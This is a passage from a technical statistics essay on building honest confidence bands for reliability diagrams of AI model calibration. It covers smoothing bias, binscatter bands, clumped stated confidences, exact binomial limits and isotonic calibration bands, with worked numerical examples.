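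*Closed-form estimation and uniform inference in additively separable triangular models* (2026) proves a bound on its band's coverage error, but notes that the constant in the bound depends on the distribution that generated the data, so the theorem does not establish that the band is honest.

### Why the band can't shrink on its own

Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved that a band cannot, in general, allow for rough curves and still narrow when the data look smooth.

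For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with evenly spread confidences. If it is perfectly calibrated, its calibration curve is the diagonal. Another curve that fits within $M=20$ follows the diagonal except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it rises into a bump 5 points high. If the bump were real, even a researcher who knew its exact shape and location in advance, and who accepted a 5% rate of false alarms, would detect it in only about 22% of data sets.

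An interval for the curve at 0.5 that is honest for $M=20$ has to contain 0.55 at least 95% of the time when the bump is present. When the bump is absent, the interval can exclude 0.55 at most about 22% of the time, since otherwise checking whether it excludes 0.55 would be a better test for the bump than the best possible one. The same argument applies to a dip to 0.45. So even when the model is perfectly calibrated, the interval contains both 0.45 and 0.55 in more than half of all data sets, and is then at least 0.10 long. A researcher who knew the curve was straight could use an interval about 0.05 long.

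By Low's theorem, within classes defined by bounds on derivatives, an honest interval cannot shrink at a faster rate than one of fixed length built for the worst curve in the class. But some estimators reach the best possible rate even when the analyst doesn't know how smooth the curve is, as Giné and Nickl (2010) explain in *Confidence bands in density estimation*. When the curve is smooth, the analyst therefore gets a better estimate but can't safely narrow the interval to match.

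Giné and Nickl's way out is to exclude the troublesome curves. Their self-similarity condition requires the largest bias along the curve to lie between two multiples of the same power of the bandwidth:

$$b_1h^t\le\max_x|\mathrm{E}\,\hat m(x)-m(x)|\le b_2h^t\quad\text{for all small }h.$$

The lower limit matters most because it rules out curves that look smooth at wide bandwidths but are rough at narrow ones. An analyst can therefore measure the bias at wide bandwidths, where it is large, and infer it at narrow ones, where it is small. Giné and Nickl show that the excluded densities form a topologically negligible set, and *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) reports that a slightly weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient.

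The excluded curves may not be negligible in practice. A symmetric smoother reproduces a straight line without bias, so the condition would exclude the diagonal if applied to calibration curves, at least away from the edges.

Even under this condition, the width of an adaptive band depends on a quantity $\varepsilon$ that cannot be determined from the data. Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, proves that the width must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-1/(2\gamma+1)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is essentially the ratio $b_1/b_2$ and $\gamma$ is the order of smoothness. For curves with a bounded second derivative, $\gamma=2$, so making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller widens the band by 58%. Giné and Nickl did not recommend their bands for practical use without a thorough study of finite samples.

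Shape constraints are a more attractive way to handle smoothing bias, when they are true. If a curve never decreases, the average over a window to the left of $x$ is at most $m(x)$ in expectation, and the average over a window to the right is at least $m(x)$. The analyst therefore knows the sign of each bias and needs no bound on its size. The left-hand average minus a margin for noise is a lower limit for $m(x)$, and the right-hand average plus a margin is an upper limit. If the margins allow for every window at once, the analyst can keep the tightest limits at each point, which come from wide windows where the curve is flat and narrow ones where it is steep.

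Doss and VandenBerg (2026), in *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints*, extend this method to unevenly spread data with unequal noise, for monotone or convex curves. Their bands are honest and, apart from logarithmic factors, shrink as fast as they would if the analyst knew how smooth the curve was. The paper applies the bands to the effect of nurse staffing on hospital performance. The method suits right-or-wrong answers because its bands cover the mean of the outcomes. Some earlier shape-constrained bands cover the median, which is of little use when every outcome is 0 or 1. Isotonic calibration bands also assume a monotone curve.

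### Remedies and their prices

Undersmoothing is the simplest remedy. In the example with 2,500 questions, narrowing the bandwidth from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the bias from 1 standard error to 0.17 and restores coverage to almost 95%, but makes the interval about 43% wider. A simultaneous band also needs a larger critical value, because the range now spans more bandwidths. Hall and Horowitz complain that undersmoothed bands are wiggly as well as wide, and that there is no widely used method for choosing how much to undersmooth.

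Armstrong and Kolesár show that undersmoothing implicitly assumes a bound on $M$. With a bandwidth of 0.1 and 2,500 questions, the nominal 95% interval has at least 94% coverage only if $M$ is no larger than about 3.4. They recommend stating the bound and enlarging the critical value to match. If the worst-case bias is $b$ standard errors, the right critical value is the 95% quantile of $|N(b,1)|$, the absolute value of a normal variable with mean $b$ and variance one. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) tabulates these values. At the bandwidth that minimises the worst-case mean squared error, $b=1/2$ and the critical value is 2.18 instead of 1.96. This makes the interval 11% wider, but the analyst can keep a good bandwidth instead of shrinking it until the bias is negligible.

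Each of these bias-aware intervals covers the curve at only one point. A simple way to get a band is to add the worst-case bias, $Mh^2/6$ for a uniform kernel, to both sides of an ordinary simultaneous band. With a critical value of 3.0 and a worst-case bias of half a standard error, each side extends 3.5 standard errors. The band is slightly conservative, because the bias at any one point can't be large in both directions.

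Honest intervals also reduce power. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) describes a "dead zone" that extends twice the bias bound on each side of the hypothesised value. In the worst case, an honest test detects a departure within this zone no more often than it raises a false alarm. With $M=2$ and a bandwidth of 0.15, the zone extends 1.5 points. Freeman proves that no honest procedure avoids this loss.

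Robust bias correction estimates the bias, subtracts it, and enlarges the standard error to account for the noise in that estimate. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a local quadratic using a bandwidth suited to a local linear fit. Armstrong and Kolesár find that coverage is excellent at a good bandwidth, but the intervals are about 30% longer than bias-aware ones.

Coverage depends heavily on that bandwidth. In their simulations with 500 observations, the version with a standard automatic bandwidth had very poor coverage for at least one of six test curves. The automatic rule is based on an estimate of the curvature at the point of interest. If the curve happens to be nearly straight there, the rule gives a very wide window that includes bends farther away.

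Cavaliere, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved inference for nonparametric regression and regression-discontinuity designs*, present a bias correction that gives shorter intervals. Their bootstrap smooths the fitted curve again, as if it were the true curve, and uses the resulting change to estimate the bias of the first smoothing. They then adjust the bootstrap's quantiles for the noise in this estimate, a step called prepivoting. The intervals are 17% shorter than those from robust bias correction for the popular Epanechnikov kernel, and 14 to 16% shorter for the other four kernels they consider. The method needs no second bandwidth, and some versions need no resampling. However, the guarantee is pointwise, and it assumes independent observations and a second derivative that varies smoothly near the point.

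Kim and Choi (2026), in *Simultaneous inference for additive regression*, correct the bias of a whole band. They study outcomes that are a sum of curves, one for each explanatory variable. Since the bias is proportional to $h^2$, they estimate each curve at several bandwidths, fit a straight line to the results against $h^2$, and use its slope to remove the bias. In the example above, the expected estimates at 50% confidence are 25.33% for a bandwidth of 0.1 and 26.33% for 0.2, and the line through them reaches 25% at $h=0$. The critical value comes from a Gumbel-type limit. In simulations, the bands covered the true curve about as well as bands built with all the other curves known. The full correction applies only away from the edges of the range.

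The table compares the pointwise methods at a confidence of 0.5, with 2,500 evenly spread questions and a uniform kernel. The figures come from the formulas above and a normal approximation. One column uses the squared curve. The last column uses the same standard errors and a curve with a kink at 0.5, where the slope increases by 1.

| Method | Bandwidth | Half-width, points | Coverage, squared curve | Coverage at the kink |
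|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 2.6 | 83% | 4% |
| Undersmoothing | 0.10 | 3.8 | 95% | 75% |
| Bias-aware, $M=2$ | 0.15 | 3.4 | 95% | 41% |
| Robust bias correction | 0.15 | 4.6 | 95% | 91% |
| Prepivoted bootstrap | 0.15 | 4.0 | 95% | 76% |

Of the four intervals that work on the smooth curve, the bias-aware interval is the shortest, but it fails worst when its stated bound is false.

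Lepski's method chooses the bandwidth from the data. The analyst computes the curve at many bandwidths and picks the widest one whose estimate agrees, within noise, with the estimates at all narrower ones. Older versions set the allowance for noise with conservative inequalities, which made it too large for moderate samples. Chernozhukov and colleagues calculate the allowance by applying the multiplier bootstrap to the differences between estimates.

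The critical value for their band must then cover all candidate bandwidths, and the analyst adds a multiple of the bootstrap quantile for the differences to allow for the remaining bias. A multiple of 0.5 worked well in their small simulation study. If the critical value were 3.2 and the quantile for the differences were 4.0, the band would extend 3.2 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 5.2 standard errors on each side. In theory the multiple must exceed a constant that depends on the unknown class of curves. The proof is for densities and requires self-similarity, so the method still depends on an assumption about roughness even though it automates the choice of bandwidth.

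### Kinks and jumps

At a kink, the slope jumps, so no value of $M$ is large enough. If the slope changes by $\Delta$, a uniform window centred on the kink has bias $\Delta h/4$. This bias shrinks in proportion to $h$ instead of $h^2$, so undersmoothing requires a much smaller $h$. Bias corrections remove only part of the bias, because they estimate a second derivative that doesn't exist at the kink. In the table's example, a local quadratic removes five-eighths of the bias and the prepivoted bootstrap removes a third.

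An analyst who expects kinks can bound the slope instead of the curvature. The squared curve's slope never exceeds 2, but a bias-aware interval that uses only this bound has a half-width of about 8.9 points, compared with 3.4 under the curvature bound. Neumeyer and colleagues allow kinks in their honest band for bin averages, but this requires narrow bins. Lepski's method can handle a kink if it considers a wide enough range of bandwidths, but it picks one bandwidth for the whole curve, so a single kink widens the band everywhere.

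A jump is worse, because just beside it half of a symmetric window lies on the wrong side. The bias there is half the height of the jump at every bandwidth. Undersmoothing narrows the affected stretch without reducing the error inside it. Kim and Choi's extrapolation doesn't help at that point either, because there is no trend to remove. For a jump of 10 points, the four corrected intervals in the table have between 15% and 43% coverage right beside it. A simultaneous band has to cover the whole curve, so it fails if it misses there.

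Monotone bands tolerate kinks and upward jumps, but not drops. An analyst who knows where a jump is can solve the problem by fitting each side separately, as economists do at a policy cutoff. But analysts rarely know where a scaling curve breaks.

### The bound has to come from outside

Data can show that a proposed $M$ is too small, since a curve sometimes bends by far more than noise can explain, but they can't show that $M$ is large enough. In the example with 1,000 questions, the best test usually failed to distinguish a straight line from a curve with $M=20$. Armstrong and Kolesár offer a rule of thumb that estimates $M$ from the data. It did reasonably well on their six test curves, but they stress that no such rule can maintain coverage over the whole class.

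Accounting for smoothing bias can change a finding. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study of American counties that received help in applying for Head Start, a federal programme for young children. The original estimates were reductions of 1.1 to 1.9 child deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of 2.15 in counties without the help. The reported p-values were between 0.027 and 0.081, but were calculated without accounting for smoothing bias. When Armstrong and Kolesár set an explicit bound on the curvature, the uncertainty was much larger unless they assumed the curve was almost straight.

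They recommend choosing $M$ from knowledge of the problem and repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. For a reliability diagram, the largest $M$ at which a conclusion still holds is useful to report. Suppose 42% of 750 answers with confidences between 0.35 and 0.65 are right, and the researcher chose in advance to test for overconfidence at 0.5. The bias-aware interval excludes 0.5 for every $M$ up to about 13. A reader who doubts this result would have to believe that the curve's slope could change by more than 1.3 between confidences of 0.5 and 0.6.

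## Do smoothed-curve bands work for reliability diagrams?

Economists have a standard way to put a simultaneous band around a binned scatter plot, or binscatter, which is a reliability diagram with different labels. To make a binscatter, the analyst sorts observations into bins by one variable, such as the tax rate, and plots the average of another, such as the number of patents, in each bin. In a reliability diagram, the first variable is a model's confidence and the second is whether its answer was right. In the AI literature, *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) makes the same connection by describing binning as a way to regress outcomes on predictions.

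### What ten dots estimate

*On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) points out that the plot shows dots, but the estimate behind them is a step function. Every confidence in a bin gets the same estimated success rate. A perfectly calibrated model's true curve rises by 10 points between confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, so a flat step across that bin is wrong by about 5 points at each edge.

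This error doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to compare each bin's success rate with its mean confidence. For a calibrated model, the two agree on average in every bin, however wide. Ten intervals with the Šidák critical value of 2.80 therefore test calibration without assuming smoothness, if each bin contains enough predictions for the normal approximation to hold. But the intervals cover only the ten bin averages, not the whole curve, so a model that is overconfident at 0.81 and underconfident at 0.89 can pass the test because the errors cancel within the bin.

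Cattaneo and colleagues warn that even if no straight line passes through all such intervals, a researcher can't conclude that the true curve bends. That conclusion requires a band for the curve itself, which needs more bins as the data accumulate.

### Building the band

The method first sorts the answers by confidence and divides the sorted list into $J$ quantile bins, each with the same number of answers. The usual reliability diagram instead uses bins of equal width, which can leave some of them almost empty.

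The next step is to choose $J$. More bins reduce the error from the flat steps but leave fewer answers in each bin. Cattaneo and colleagues show that the mean squared error, averaged over the observations, is approximately

$$\frac{J}{n}V+\frac{B}{J^2},\qquad V=\mathrm{E}\,\sigma^2(X),\qquad B=\frac1{12}\,\mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{m'(X)}{f(X)}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome at each confidence, $m'$ is the slope of the true curve and $f$ is the density of the confidences. The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. The best number of bins is $(2Bn/V)^{1/3}$, rounded up.

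For a calibrated model whose confidences are evenly spread from 0 to 1, $V=1/6$ and $B=1/12$, so the formula reduces to $J=n^{1/3}$. This gives six bins for 200 answers, the customary ten for 1,000, and 22 for 10,000. In practice $V$ and $B$ are unknown, so the software estimates them from a preliminary fit.

The number of bins the rule picks can differ a lot from the number researchers use by habit. Cattaneo and colleagues reanalysed a study of taxes and innovation in the United States with about 3,000 observations, and their rule picked 11 bins instead of the 100 in the original plot.

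With this number of bins, the bias is large enough relative to the standard error that a band around the staircase would cover the true curve too rarely. The third step is therefore a robust bias correction. The analyst keeps the same bins but fits a higher-order curve within each one, such as a sloping line instead of a flat step, and usually joins the pieces at the bin edges. The band is centred on this second fit and uses its standard errors. The plotted dots can still be the plain bin averages, so they may not lie in the middle of the band.

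The last step is to simulate the critical value. Joined lines in ten bins have 11 free coefficients. The computer draws 11 standard normal numbers and combines them into a random curve with the same estimated covariances as the error in the fit. From there, the simulation works like the multiplier bootstrap. Cattaneo and colleagues explain that no Gaussian process can match the whole error curve, because the data determine the bin edges. They therefore match only its maximum, an idea they took from Chernozhukov and colleagues.

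In the tax study, a straight line fits inside the finished band.

The guarantee is for large samples and is weak at realistic sizes. One condition in the 2019 proof is that $J^2(\log J)^6/n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With $J=n^{1/3}$, it is about 15 for 1,000 answers and keeps growing until there are about 66 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the band may work well with far fewer answers, though the theorem doesn't show this.

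### What AI researchers draw instead

Many AI papers show reliability diagrams without error bars. One example is *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, and tests them on 1,000 mathematics questions with three responses each. Its diagrams connect the bin averages into curves without error bars and leave out bins with fewer than ten responses.

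Leaving out small bins does not bias the others, because the rule depends only on how many responses a bin holds, not on how many are right. But a threshold of ten responses is low. If seven of ten answers are right, an exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.35 to 0.93, even before correcting for looking at several bins. A point based on ten responses looks the same on the plot as one based on a thousand.

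Binned diagrams also appear in laboratory reports. Błasiok and Nakkiran cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as an example.

They propose replacing the bins with a kernel smoother, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues adopted this for ConfidenceBench, their benchmark of 200 questions with three runs per model. To choose the bandwidth $\sigma$, the analyst smooths the gaps between outcome and confidence at each possible $\sigma$ and computes the average absolute size of the smoothed gap. This average falls as $\sigma$ grows, and the method picks the $\sigma$ that equals the average. That number, called SmoothECE, is unusual in being both the calibration error and the bandwidth.

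With the standard bandwidth, the worse a model's calibration is, the more its curve is smoothed. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 has a SmoothECE of 0.059 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 0.115, so Gemini's curve averages over a neighbourhood about twice as wide as Claude's.

Błasiok and Nakkiran chose this rule to get a well-behaved measure of calibration error, and they say their aim differs from that of ordinary regression. But the rule makes the plotted curve a poor basis for a confidence band, because the bandwidth for a miscalibrated model does not shrink as the sample grows.

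Suppose the overconfident model, whose success rate is the square of its confidence, has evenly spread confidences. It is never underconfident, so smoothing doesn't cancel any of the gaps, and SmoothECE equals the average gap, 1/6. With a bandwidth of 1/6, the smoothed curve at 50% confidence centres on 27.8% instead of 25%. At 100% confidence, the model is always right, but the smoothed curve centres on 76%. With 1,000 answers, this 24-point error is more than ten standard errors. More answers would narrow a band around the curve without moving it closer to the true success rate.

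The markings on these diagrams are also easy to misread. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's plots, the thickness of the line shows the density of predictions at each confidence. A reader who takes it for an error band gets the uncertainty backwards, because the estimate is most precise where the line is thickest. The separate shaded region does show uncertainty, but it comes from a bootstrap, which captures how much the smoothed curve varies from sample to sample and not its bias. The paper labels this region "confidence intervals" in one figure, and the developers call it "confidence bands" on the PyPI page for their software, *relplot*.

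Grey can mean something else even in closely related work. In the Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the grey histograms on the reliability diagrams show the density of confidences.

### Confidences pile up on round numbers

AI researchers usually can't just use the economists' software for confidences that a model states in words, because the theory assumes that the horizontal variable has a continuous density that never falls to zero within the range. But stated confidences tend to fall on a few values.

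ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's responses are near 25%, which is the chance of guessing right among four options, or between 80% and 100%. A smoothed curve between 25% and 80% is therefore mostly an interpolation between two groups of answers, and its shape there depends more on the kernel than on the model. For some other models, the scoring rule creates extra answers at 25%, because refusals and unreadable responses count as 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano had 112 of these in 600 responses.

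Training can make the clumping worse. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded accuracy and both kinds of confidence from the start, the confidences stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They fixed this by first training only the confidence stated before reasoning, for 400 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one.

Confidence scores based on repeated sampling also clump, because they can take only a limited number of values. Nakkiran and colleagues ask a model the same question several times and use the share of responses that agree with the most common answer as its confidence score. With ten samples, that share can only be a multiple of 0.1.

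Clumped confidence scores break the method's first step, dividing the answers into quantile bins. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and rates 400 of them at exactly 95%, and those 400 occupy places 451 to 850 when the answers are sorted by confidence. With ten bins, four of the nine cut points equal 0.95, so three bins are empty and another contains about 450 answers. The rule for choosing the number of bins also fails, because it divides by the density of the confidence scores, which doesn't exist here.

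When the stated confidences take only a few distinct values, the researcher can give each value its own bin. All answers in a bin then have the same confidence, so there is no smoothing bias and no need for a bandwidth or a bound on curvature. Cattaneo and colleagues say that binning is unnecessary when the horizontal variable takes few distinct values. Błasiok and Nakkiran also recommend one bin per value in such cases. Their example is 346 daily rain forecasts from Finland, all in multiples of 10%.

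This leaves a list of proportions, and an exact binomial interval works for each one at any sample size. With a Bonferroni correction for the number of confidence values, all the intervals cover their true success rates at once with at least 95% probability, if the answers are independent. Together they form a simultaneous band over the values the model uses. The band does not cover confidences in between, but a model that never outputs 93% has no success rate at 93% to estimate.

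A model may also use some values only once or twice. The intervals for these values are valid but too wide to be informative, and each extra value makes the correction stricter for all the others. The researcher can limit the analysis to values with at least, say, 50 answers. The guarantee still holds, because the counts don't depend on which answers are right. It would no longer hold if the researcher chose the values with the largest apparent miscalibration.

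In the extreme case, a model gives every answer the same confidence. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, created this case artificially by replacing all of an image classifier's confidences with its average accuracy on separate data. On 40,000 test images, the binned calibration error fell from 9.42 to 0.18 points, although the confidences no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An interval around the single point on this diagram would be very narrow and would probably contain the diagonal. It would correctly support the claim that the model is calibrated, but calibration is nearly useless in this case.

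### Sixty right out of sixty

Probabilities taken directly from a model's output, such as those it assigns to each letter on a multiple-choice question, don't clump on round numbers. But when a capable model answers easy questions, most of these probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

Quantile bins handle the crowding, because each bin still gets the same number of answers. But the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is $m(x)(1-m(x))$, which vanishes as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. The theorems of Cattaneo and colleagues and of Neumeyer and colleagues both require the variance to stay above some positive number.

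Suppose that one of ten bins contains 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.98, and all 60 are right. The estimated success rate is 1, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1\times0}{60}}=0.$$

The usual interval therefore has zero width. It excludes 0.98, so the researcher would conclude that the model is underconfident. But a model with a true success rate of 98% gets all 60 right about 30% of the time.

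A larger critical value does not help, because it multiplies a standard error of zero. The multiplier bootstrap also fails, because all the residuals in the bin are zero. Fitting a sloping line within the bin does not help either, since it also fits the 60 outcomes perfectly. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019), the software article by Cattaneo and colleagues, includes a version based on logistic regression, which keeps estimated success rates between 0 and 1. But when a bin with no wrong answers is fitted separately, the best-fitting logistic coefficient is infinite, so that version has no usable standard error either.

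An exact calculation asks which success rates could plausibly produce 60 right answers. With ten bins and two-sided intervals, each side of each interval may miss with a probability of 0.25%. The lower limit is therefore the success rate $p$ at which 60 right out of 60 has a probability of 0.25%:

$$p^{60}=0.0025,\qquad p=0.0025^{1/60}\approx0.905.$$

The interval runs from 0.905 to 1, which includes 0.98. Ruling out a success rate of 95% by this standard takes 117 answers without a mistake, and ruling out 99% takes 597.

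The usual interval also has poor coverage on average. If the true success rate is 99%, all 60 answers will be correct about 55% of the time, and whenever that happens the interval misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore about 45%, whether the critical value is 1.96 or 2.80.

The problem also affects bins that do contain errors. Suppose the true success rate is 95% and a bin has 100 answers. An interval with a critical value of 2.80 should miss the true rate about 0.5% of the time, but it misses 3.7% of the time, mostly in samples with no wrong answers or only one. That one bin accounts for most of the 5% miss rate allowed for the whole band. With 1,000 answers, the interval's miss rate is about 0.7%, which is close enough for most purposes.

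As a rough guide, a bin needs about 50 expected wrong answers and 50 expected right ones for the normal approximation to be accurate at the strict levels that a simultaneous band requires. At a success rate of 99%, that means 5,000 answers in one bin. Plotting the log-odds of the confidence, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, does not change this, because quantile bins depend only on the order of the confidences and so contain the same answers.

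### How much data the band needs

The economists' band suits a continuous confidence score spread over the middle of the scale, such as the output of a separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right. The sample size then determines whether the band is narrow enough to be useful.

The table gives approximate half-widths in percentage points where the success rate is about 50%. It assumes independent answers, evenly spread confidences and a calibrated model. The band fits joined lines over the optimal number of bins and takes its critical values from Sun and Loader's tube formula. Its width varies because the joined lines are estimated less precisely at the bin edges than in the middle of a bin. The last column shows the intervals for ten plain bin averages, with a critical value of 2.80.

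| Answers | Bins for the band | Band, middle of a bin | Band, edge of a bin | Ten bin averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | ±20 | ±34 | ±31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | ±12 | ±20 | ±14 |
| 3,000 | 15 | ±9 | ±15 | ±8 |
| 10,000 | 22 | ±6 | ±10 | ±4 |

With 200 answers, the size of ConfidenceBench, the band would reveal only very large miscalibration. With 1,000, it can detect a gap of about 20 points anywhere except near the ends of the scale, though its exact coverage at that size is uncertain. Several thousand independent answers are a more sensible minimum, and three responses to each of 1,000 questions do not count as 3,000 independent answers. Even then, the ten averages are a better choice for a researcher who only wants to know whether the model is calibrated. At 10,000 answers, their intervals are less than half as wide as the band at its widest, and the test doesn't require a smooth curve.

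For confidences stated in words, exact intervals for the separate values are better at every sample size. For output probabilities, it often makes sense to use both methods. The researcher can draw the band over the middle of the scale, where every bin has enough right and wrong answers, and use exact intervals for a few wide bins near 0 and 1. If the band and the exact intervals as a group are each allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, the whole diagram has about 95% coverage. The researcher has to set the boundaries from the confidences alone, before looking at which answers are right.

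## Can a reliability diagram be bounded without assuming smoothness?

A reliability diagram can be bounded without assuming smoothness if we assume that a model's success rate never falls as its confidence rises. Statisticians call such a calibration curve isotonic. This assumption is more natural for a reliability diagram than the limit a smoothed band needs on how sharply the true curve can bend, which has to come from outside the data. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) uses the isotonic assumption to build a band that needs no bandwidth or Gaussian approximation. The band is valid at any sample size if the answers are independent, even when the true curve has kinks and upward jumps.

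A test for perfect calibration remains valid when the band assumes an isotonic calibration curve, because the diagonal is isotonic. If the model is calibrated, a 95% band excludes part of the diagonal in at most 5% of samples.

### Bounds from every run of answers

Let $p_i$ be the true success rate at the confidence of answer $i$, with the answers sorted from least to most confident. Let $Z$ be the number of correct answers among any $m$ consecutive answers, from answer $j$ to answer $k$. If the curve is isotonic, each of these answers has a success rate between $p_j$ and $p_k$. So $Z$ tends to be at least as large as the number correct among $m$ answers with success rate $p_j$, and at most as large as the number correct among $m$ answers with success rate $p_k$.

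Exact binomial limits, computed as if the whole run had a single success rate, are therefore still valid for its two ends. Let $u$ and $\ell$ solve

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,u)\le Z\big)=\delta,\qquad P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,\ell)\ge Z\big)=\delta.$$

Then $p_j\le u$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $p_k\ge\ell$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. (If every answer is right, $u$ is 1, and if every answer is wrong, $\ell$ is 0.)

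Under monotonicity, an upper limit on $p_j$ also holds at every lower confidence, and a lower limit on $p_k$ also holds at every higher one. At confidence $x$, the band's upper edge is therefore the smallest $u$ among all runs that start at $x$ or above, and its lower edge is the largest $\ell$ among all runs that end at $x$ or below.

Picking the tightest limits is safe only if all of them hold at once. With $N$ distinct confidence values there are $N(N+1)/2$ runs, since answers with the same confidence stay together. Each run gives two limits, for a total of $N^2+N$. Setting $\delta=\alpha/(N^2+N)$ keeps the chance that any limit fails below $\alpha$.

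### Ten confidence values

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of ten confidence levels, 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. The numbers of correct answers, in order, are 47, 54, 57, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 75 and 77. There are 55 runs of consecutive levels, each with an upper and a lower limit, so a 95% band uses $\delta=0.05/110\approx0.00045$ for each limit. The corresponding critical value of the normal distribution is about 3.32.

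Three runs start at 85%:

| Run | Right answers | Upper limit at 85% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% only | 74 of 100 | 0.868 |
| 85% and 90% | 149 of 200 | 0.839 |
| 85% to 95% | 226 of 300 | 0.830 |

The longest run gives the lowest upper limit, 0.830. Runs that start at 90% or 95% also apply, but their upper limits are higher. The best lower limit is 0.627, from the 300 answers between 75% and 85% confidence, of which 216 were right. The band at 85% therefore extends from 0.627 to 0.830. The model is overconfident there because the whole band is below 0.85.

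Ten separate exact intervals with a Bonferroni correction would not have established this, because the one at 85% runs from 0.601 to 0.852, which just includes 0.85. The isotonic band has a stricter critical value, but it more than makes up for that because it also uses answers from neighbouring confidences. This helps most where the curve is flat, as it is at the top of this diagram.

### Simulations and a million births

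Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the band on 1,000 simulated data sets for each combination of curve and sample size. The curves included smooth, kinked and staircase shapes, and the samples ranged from 512 to 32,768 observations. For all the isotonic curves, coverage was above 0.998, and 162 of the 192 coverage rates they plot were exactly one. These rates are averages over the predictions, so they don't show how often the band covered a whole curve; the guarantee of that coverage comes from the proof.

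A competing band, which assumes a particular formula for the calibration curve, rarely reached its stated coverage unless the model was calibrated or the curve was S-shaped. It did worst on the curves with kinks and jumps.

Coverage so close to one means the isotonic band is wider than necessary. Runs that overlap heavily tend to fail together, but the correction adds their chances of failing as if they always failed separately. Dimitriadis and colleagues advise using at least 5,000 observations. For a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences, rounded to three decimals, a rough calculation puts the isotonic band's limits at 50% confidence about 26 points from the true curve with 1,000 answers, 16 points with 5,000 and 13 points with 10,000. With 10,000 answers, the economists' smoothed band would be within 6 to 10 points. Wherever the curve slopes, halving the isotonic band's width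 takes more than eight times as many answers.

The band is far more informative in very large samples. Dimitriadis and colleagues used American birth records from 2017 to fit three models that predict whether a baby will weigh less than 2,500 grams, then checked them on 1,000,000 held-out births. For the best model, the band contains the diagonal everywhere. At a predicted 5% chance of low weight, the band for the true rate runs from 4.6% to 6.7%.

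The standard Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed counts in bins, rejects perfect calibration for this same model with a p-value of essentially zero. The two results are compatible because, with a million cases, the test can detect errors too small for the conservative band to detect. The band limits how miscalibrated the model could be, which the p-value does not, but I would not read it as evidence that the model is perfectly calibrated.

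### Wider bands and other outcomes

*Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression* (Yang and Barber, 2017) gives an earlier band, which starts from the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes by least squares. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this curve by merging neighbouring groups whenever the success rate falls from one to the next. If 72 of 100 answers are right at one confidence level and 69 of 100 at the next highest, it estimates 0.705 for both.

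In the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues adapted to right-or-wrong outcomes, each limit is the average of this fitted curve over a run, plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big((N^2+N)/\alpha\big)}{2m}}.$$

This margin depends on the length of the run but not on the success rate, so it is wider than necessary when that rate is near 0 or 1. For a run of 60 right answers out of 60 in a diagram with ten confidence values, the lower limit is 0.747, compared with 0.880 from the exact calculation. In the example above, Yang and Barber's band at 85% runs from 0.607 to 0.867 and no longer excludes 0.85. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that their band always lies inside Yang and Barber's. The wider band has the advantage that it still covers the isotonic curve closest to the truth when the true curve is not isotonic.

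*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the exact construction to counts, waiting times and other outcomes that aren't just right or wrong. The analyst must know the type of distribution and how spread out it is.

Their simulations show how much the number of distinct predictions matters. They generated data sets of 1,000 outcomes with six possible means, from 10 to 15, and added 0.5 to every outcome so that the predictions were too low. The band detected this error in 29% of data sets when it treated all 1,000 observations as separate points, and in 99.5% when they first grouped observations with the same prediction, leaving six points. False alarms were rare either way, at 0.5% without grouping and 1.6% with it. Observations can be grouped in the same way when a language model states its confidence in round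 numbers.

### Bars around the diagonal

Many reliability diagrams instead show the uncertainty around the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith do this with consistency bars, which they compute by simulating outcomes as if every forecast were reliable. A point outside its bar is evidence against calibration, but we can infer little about the true success rate from a point inside its bar.

For example, if a model is 90% confident in each of ten answers, the 95% consistency bar runs from seven to ten correct, so seven correct answers are consistent with perfect calibration. But a model with a true success rate of 50% would also get at least seven right about 17% of the time. A confidence interval around the observed 70% shows this uncertainty because it includes both 50% and 90%.

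Consistency bars take their width from the stated confidence, so unlike the usual confidence interval, they don't shrink to zero when all the answers in a bin are right.

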